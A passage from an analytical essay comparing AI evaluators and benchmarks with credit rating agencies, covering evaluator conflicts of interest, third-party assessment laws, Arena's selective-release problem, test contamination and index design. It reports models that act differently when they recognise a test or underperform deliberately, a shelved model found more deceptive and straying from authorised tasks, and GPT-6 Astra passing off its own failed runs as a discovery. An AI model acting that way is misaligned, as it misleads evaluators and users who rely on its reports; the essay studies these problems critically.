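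The first example shows the limits of his complaint, because his source for it is METR's own disclosures. METR told readers about the job talks even though it could answer "No" to the checklist's question about employment. Clause 2.4 arguably covers a job offer already, since its general wording includes any relevant conflict. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer the specific questions on it, and adding "in the past four years, or in prospect" would take very little effort.

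None of the examples shows that anyone softened a finding. Former employees may be unusually hard on a company, and they know where to look for problems. Griffin and Tang tested for bias in CDO ratings by comparing two groups at one agency. A comparable test of AI evaluators would need several of them, some with ties to the developer and some without, to assess the same model separately.

Goodfire, an AI research company, is an example of the problem raised in the objection to clause 2.2. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had invested in Goodfire the year before. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but not to turn down the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public information shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Any bias from such a stake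 would presumably make the evaluator harsher on OpenAI.

### Donors who own shares

Much of Bak-Coleman's first essay is about wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund evaluators. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Much of the money comes from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their donations and often regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to the movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded those companies' evaluators through a charity.

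He expects defenders to reply that some of the donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this doesn't answer the criticism, because the public has to be able to see that an evaluator is independent. His test, borrowed from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading a full account of the conflicts.

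That is a fair test of whether people will trust the evaluators, but it doesn't reliably show which way they are biased. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if its models look safe, but may also be giving out of fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and may prefer evaluators who take that fear seriously. Outsiders can't tell which motive is stronger. The rating agencies' bias was easier to predict, because the sellers who paid them always wanted higher ratings.

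Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with future access. An evaluator may write a lenient report now in the hope of being invited back next year, and no disclosure form would reveal that motive. The AI Evaluator Forum had at least addressed this problem before he wrote, in its open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The letter asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings. It also calls for funding arrangements that would survive such findings, and for access equal to that of a developer's own highly privileged employees. It does not say what would happen to a developer that declined to invite an evaluator back.

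Current practice falls short of the letter's standards in places. The letter limits redactions to a few critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and calls for a time limit on the process. Anthropic's agreement with METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information, although the reason it gave would probably count as intellectual property. The letter also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. The consultancy Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Claude to Accenture's clients. Anthropic's criteria say evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but the relationship looks like the kind of commercial tie the letter rules out.

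### Auditors and rating agencies as precedents

People who want more AI evaluation usually point to financial audit, where shared accounting rules, licences and an oversight board took decades to build, while sceptics point to the rating agencies. Langenbucher treats auditors and rating agencies as gatekeepers, private parties who can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate. In the standard theory, a gatekeeper stays honest because its reputation with many clients is worth more than anything it could earn by helping one of them cheat.

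She says this fails when outsiders can't tell that the gatekeeper made a mistake, when one client matters too much, or when the gatekeeper also sells consulting. Reputation also matters less when markets are euphoric. Several of these conditions hold for AI. There are few frontier developers, accounting firms and consultancies sell them other services, and enthusiasm for AI is high. It can also be very hard to show that an evaluation was wrong. If METR judges the risk of a catastrophe to be low and none occurs, the judgement may have been right or the company may have been lucky, as with AAA ratings in the good years.

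The comparison with rating agencies is weaker on two other points. Unlike an agency, METR would have earned nothing extra from a favourable result on Mythos 5.1. METR's reports are also harder to misuse as a stamp of approval, because they run to many pages and contain open disagreements, whereas a rating was a single grade. Busy buyers of AI would probably prefer a simple grade. Langenbucher recommends short certificates or scores for individual systems, along with fuller disclosure of methods. A certificate or score would help users who can't read a technical report, but it would also give developers a single result to aim for.

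Financial audit is an imperfect template for AI evaluation. Fathom points out that an auditor examines a fixed set of books for a particular date, while an AI system may behave differently after an update. Langenbucher argues against making AI evaluators strictly liable (liable for harm even without negligence), as some have proposed for financial gatekeepers. The rules for AI are still changing, so a court would often have no settled standard for what the evaluator should have found. She prefers accreditation, rules on independence, and a body inside the client company, similar to an audit committee, that can understand the evaluator's reports.

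After the 2008 crisis, the European Union told financial institutions not to rely solely or mechanically on credit ratings. This lesson hardly appears in the proposals for AI. Better rating agencies would not have helped investors who checked nothing but the rating, and better AI evaluators would not help a firm that bought a system only because it had a certificate.

### Laws that turn a test into permission

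Before 2008, under financial regulations, whether some investors could hold a security depended on its credit rating. The main laws on frontier AI models do not yet give a private evaluator's opinion that kind of legal force.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice should also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Developers do not need an evaluator's approval to sell a model. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should count as qualified and independent.

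The Act does more about access, because it lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, a draft regulation would specify what this access includes, such as the model's weights, the computers it runs on and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. An expert appointed this way would not need the developer's goodwill to be invited back, and this is the only arrangement described here that removes that dependence instead of asking people to disclose it.

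California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies mostly on developers' own plans and on incident reports. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not make this a condition for releasing a model.

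Two kinds of law do make permission to use AI depend on a private party's test, though for narrower uses. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no pass mark. Employers therefore have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, because a bad result also satisfies the law, though it may embarrass them or invite a lawsuit.

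European product law is closer to the old ratings rules. Makers of many medical devices, including some that contain AI, need a certificate from a "notified body" before they can sell them. They choose and pay the notified body, which is often a private company. Langenbucher takes notified bodies as a model because governments accredit them, but accreditation has not always been enough. The notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was using industrial silicone in its breast implants and hiding this from inspectors. The AI Act extends the use of notified bodies to certain other high-risk systems, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone those duties.

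Some American proposals would go further. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys bills in Congress and the states, and plans from the White House and industry. An early example, California's SB 813, would in its original form have let licensed private organisations certify AI models. The developer of a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence if sued over harm. A companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

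A certificate that protects against lawsuits is worth money to a developer even if nobody believes it. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages over a model's lifetime, and a certificate would halve that. The certificate would be worth up to $25 million, and a verifier known to be strict would lose business to one known to be easy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, which would create a similar incentive. One defense of such rules is that few developers will pay for a serious audit without them. But the rules would make it much more important to control who chooses the auditor, because the government, too, might care more about having the certificate than about whether it was right.

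### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also have their own reasons to take bad results seriously. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, according to a Reuters report of 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows its developer's intentions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

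OpenAI gave up a launch in a competitive market because of its own test, without an outside evaluator forcing it to, whereas S&P's managers refused to pay for a model that might have lost them deals. One difference is that a developer remains responsible for its product. Customers will blame the developer if its AI agent deceives them or breaks into other systems. A rating agency had already collected its fee and could call its rating an opinion. But responsibility for losses is not a reliable safeguard, since UBS kept $50 billion of super-senior tranches on its own books.

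The decision may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, so the company lost only weeks. Paying customers would have noticed faults of this kind. A hidden weakness that made a model more useful in everyday work would be a harder test of the same incentives. And the public learned of this model because OpenAI held it back. If another developer had found similar faults, judged them tolerable and described them mildly in a system card, outsiders would have had no easy way to tell how serious they were.

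## Studies of AI test scores: selective reporting and what scores leave out

Developers compete on benchmarks, standard tests that score AI models. A developer can raise its published score without improving its model if it makes several attempts and reports only the best, much as sellers of securities shopped for ratings.

### Publishing the best of several versions

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public ranking that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response. A statistical method turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

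In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, then use the scores to decide which to release. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for images. Academic laboratories had none. The operator, then called LMArena, ranked only publicly released models, so the public never saw the rejected versions' scores.

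To find out how much chance affects a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a developer gains by choosing. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95 per cent margin, chance moves a score by about 11 points (one standard deviation). Suppose a developer enters several equally good versions and publishes the highest score. On average, the published score is too high by this much:

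| Equally good versions tested | Excess with a margin of 21 points | Excess with four times as many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 22 | 11 |
| 50 | 25 | 12 |

A model with a 22-point lead over another should win only about 53 per cent of their contests. But an excess of 22 points can move a model up several places when four others are within a 17-point range.

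Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. By the estimate above, over a quarter of such pairs would differ by 17 points or more. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that picks the highest of many scores is taking advantage of this kind of error.

Arena's objection to the size of the gain was stronger. In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. Arena pointed out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 12 points in the table's last column.

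The excess also shrinks as new people vote. If the best of 27 versions is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes will reduce the excess to about 7 points, because the lucky first 1,000 are then a third of the total. Buyers of AAA tranches didn't get new evidence at a comparable rate. But a developer benefits most from a high score in the days after a launch, when the excess is largest.

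Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI developer that competes with the companies they criticised, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena disputed the size of the gain and denied favouring large developers, saying that anyone could test as many versions as it had capacity for. It did not dispute the number of versions Meta had tested. Equal access would be fairer to small developers, but readers of the ranking would still see only the versions that scored best.

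Arena also argued that testing helps developers find their best model, which is good for everyone. This is true if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful, but Llama 4 gives reason to doubt that. According to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference", which was different from the version that the public could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena then added the public version to the ranking.

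### What has changed since 2025

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. Under a policy dated 30 April 2026, Arena also requires a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, or if the public can't use it within two weeks of the score's publication. These rules would have exposed the Llama 4 substitution, but readers can't learn from them alone how many other versions the developer tried.

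Arena has become a large business. It launched a paid evaluation service for AI developers and other companies in September 2025, and by June 2026 the service was bringing in $100 million a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena can therefore earn money from the developers it ranks, as the rating agencies did, although visitors' votes determine the ranking.

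Two papers from autumn 2026 try to correct scores for selection. Outsiders do not know how many versions a developer has tried, so *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) calculates how much correction a claim needs for each possible number. In the example above, a lead of 20 points would be larger than the average gain from choosing among ten equal versions, but smaller than the average gain from choosing among 27.

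*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the bias exists even if every developer enters only one model and hides nothing. Any ranking reflects luck as well as ability, so the top model was probably luckier than average. The paper estimates the effect by ranking the models again on random subsets of the test, and corrects the score at every position. Neither method can show whether the test measured anything useful.

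### Leaked questions and favourable set-ups

AI models learn from large collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of a published test. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a test's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will score 68 per cent. This can happen without any cheating, because the developer may not know that the questions were there.

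Outsiders sometimes find this problem quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment fund Paradigm launched EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. ForkLog's *Errors Found in OpenAI's Blockchain Benchmark* reports that the security firm OpenZeppelin audited the test and found contaminated data and errors in its method.

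A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a test but does not include its questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions similar to those that Arena's visitors ask. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits for other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 questions, so the experiment does not measure gains on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues note that the ArenaHard and Arena rankings are 98.6 per cent correlated. But that correlation comes from ordinary models, and a model trained specifically for one test might gain much less on the other.

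There is also evidence that some developers report their scores accurately. Epoch AI compared developers' figures with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The differences were 1.6 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 2.7 for Mistral Large, all small enough to be due to chance. These developers therefore probably didn't invent or greatly inflate their results. The comparison does little to rule out leakage, because Epoch used the same questions, and a model that had memorised the answers would do well in both tests.

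Tests of AI agents leave the tester much more freedom than questions with a single right answer, because somebody has to choose the program that gives the model its tools, time and instructions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes choices at each stage that can change the final score. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 50.2 and 55.4 per cent depending on which of three such programs was used, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Developers' own set-ups generally produce higher scores than standardised ones. Using them may be fair if customers will use the same set-up, but two developers' scores are then not comparable.

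### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with new questions can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, Needham and colleagues found that some models can tell tests from ordinary use. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes a review written by ChatGPT that describes the study.

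A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, and the consequences if it does depend on the test. A model can't solve a mathematics problem just by noticing that it comes from an exam, although it could deliberately do badly. Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable. For example, a model might refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 90 per cent otherwise. If it recognised four-fifths of the test's requests, its measured refusal rate would be 97.2 per cent. An evaluator would then expect about three failures in every hundred dangerous requests outside the test, but there would be ten.

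Arena said when it announced its October funding that fixed tests stop working once models can detect them. It had an interest in saying this because it was advertising an alternative, and a fixed test can still be informative if detecting it doesn't change how the model behaves. Statisticians can look for signs of selection and leakage, such as a score that falls on fresh questions. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test may not show this drop, because it may detect that the fresh questions are a test too.

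### What a headline score hides

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out soon afterwards and roughly matched that score.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two looked about equal on the index. No model fully met the standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

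*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on an earlier round of the same project. It explains that a score of 65 means the work met 65 per cent of the requirements, and that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra allowed the other models so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Someone who read only its report could easily have believed the claim.

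The 17-point gap comes from one organisation's tasks and its own graders, so another employer might find a smaller gap or find that the other model scores higher. Hand grading is also slow and partly subjective. But a company choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them in a similar way on its own work than from the index.

Splitting an index into its parts can change how models rank, even without new tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra led the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A firm that bought GPT-6 Astra for programming because it ranked first overall would have chosen the weaker of the two for that purpose.

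The order also depends on which tests an index includes. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models and publishes its own index. On 3 September 2026, its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61 points. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, on which GPT-6 Astra was four points ahead. The models had not changed, but the firm had dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy to distinguish the best models, and added two tests of office work. It had been working on a larger revision for months, so it probably did not make the change to suit OpenAI.

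An accuracy score can also hide how often a model makes things up. Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge and measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, as a share of the questions it does not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

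Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses at a rate of 59 per cent and the other at 4 per cent:

| | Guesses at 59% | Guesses at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| "I don't know" | 16.4 | 38.4 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 28% | 3% |

The two models have the same accuracy score, but someone relying on the first will get about 15 times as many false answers. The guessing rate can also mislead on its own. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers 95 correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest gives about three wrong answers, the same as a model that answers only 30 correctly and guesses on 4 per cent of the rest. This matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test. A buyer needs both accuracy and the guessing rate, but few people will look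 for a second figure if a single index seems enough.

### Published tests and secret tests

Anyone can check a published test for mistakes, but developers can also train their models to do well on it, just as arrangers used the rating agencies' own programs to design CDOs. Private tests are harder to prepare for, which is why Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private material in its index to 40 per cent in September 2026. It planned to increase that weight further.

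The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the quality of a secret test, so they depend on its owner to look for errors and admit them. Epoch AI, for example, has kept private most of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. When it audited them, it found errors in 42 per cent, according to Digital Applied (2026). Models' scores rose after Epoch corrected the test in June 2026, but their order stayed largely the same. The errors therefore hadn't badly misled people who compared models with each other, but people who used the scores to judge how much mathematics AI could do had underestimated it.

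*Every benchmark is broken* argues that anyone should be able to report or repair a fault in a test, as with open-source software. It also calls for conference reviewers to examine the test questions, but concedes that this would be hard with private tests. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, use an AI agent to look for missing instructions and faulty grading that human checkers overlook. The owner of a private test could run such an agent without publishing the questions, although readers would still have to trust the owner's account of the results. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announces another approach, in which Epoch reviews other organisations' tests and publishes its verdicts.

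A test can be partly public. Artificial Analysis counts only the solutions as private for CritPt, a physics test in its index, so others can judge whether the questions are sensible, but developers can't simply copy the answers. An organisation can also publish old questions once it has replaced them, when they can no longer give any model an unfair advantage. Outsiders can then check whether past scores were trustworthy.

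A secret test becomes less secret the first time an evaluator uses it on a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who host their own models on Arena can collect every request that visitors send to those models. Unless a developer agrees not to keep the questions, an evaluator may need new ones for the next model.

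### How buyers use the scores

Showing that scores are imperfect is much easier than showing that buyers rely on them too much. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores, but he does not measure this. Stanford HAI's *Squashing fantastic bugs* says that developers often use benchmark scores to decide how to spend money and which models to release, but developers know far more about their models than customers do.

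South Korea used the Artificial Analysis index in a competition to choose national AI models, according to 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*. In the second round, Motif Technologies had the highest score on the index, 47, but was eliminated on the overall assessment. The result started an argument about whether developers were training models to do well on benchmarks instead of making them generally better. The index counted towards the government's decision but did not determine it, whereas before 2008 many funds could buy a security only if it had the required rating.

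A single competition can't show what ordinary companies do. Most of the British financial firms that regulators surveyed relied on suppliers' assurances. Those assurances may well include a benchmark score, but that doesn't show how many firms would have chosen differently without a score. To find out, researchers could show purchasing managers the same products with different scores, and offer some of them the results of a trial on their own company's work.
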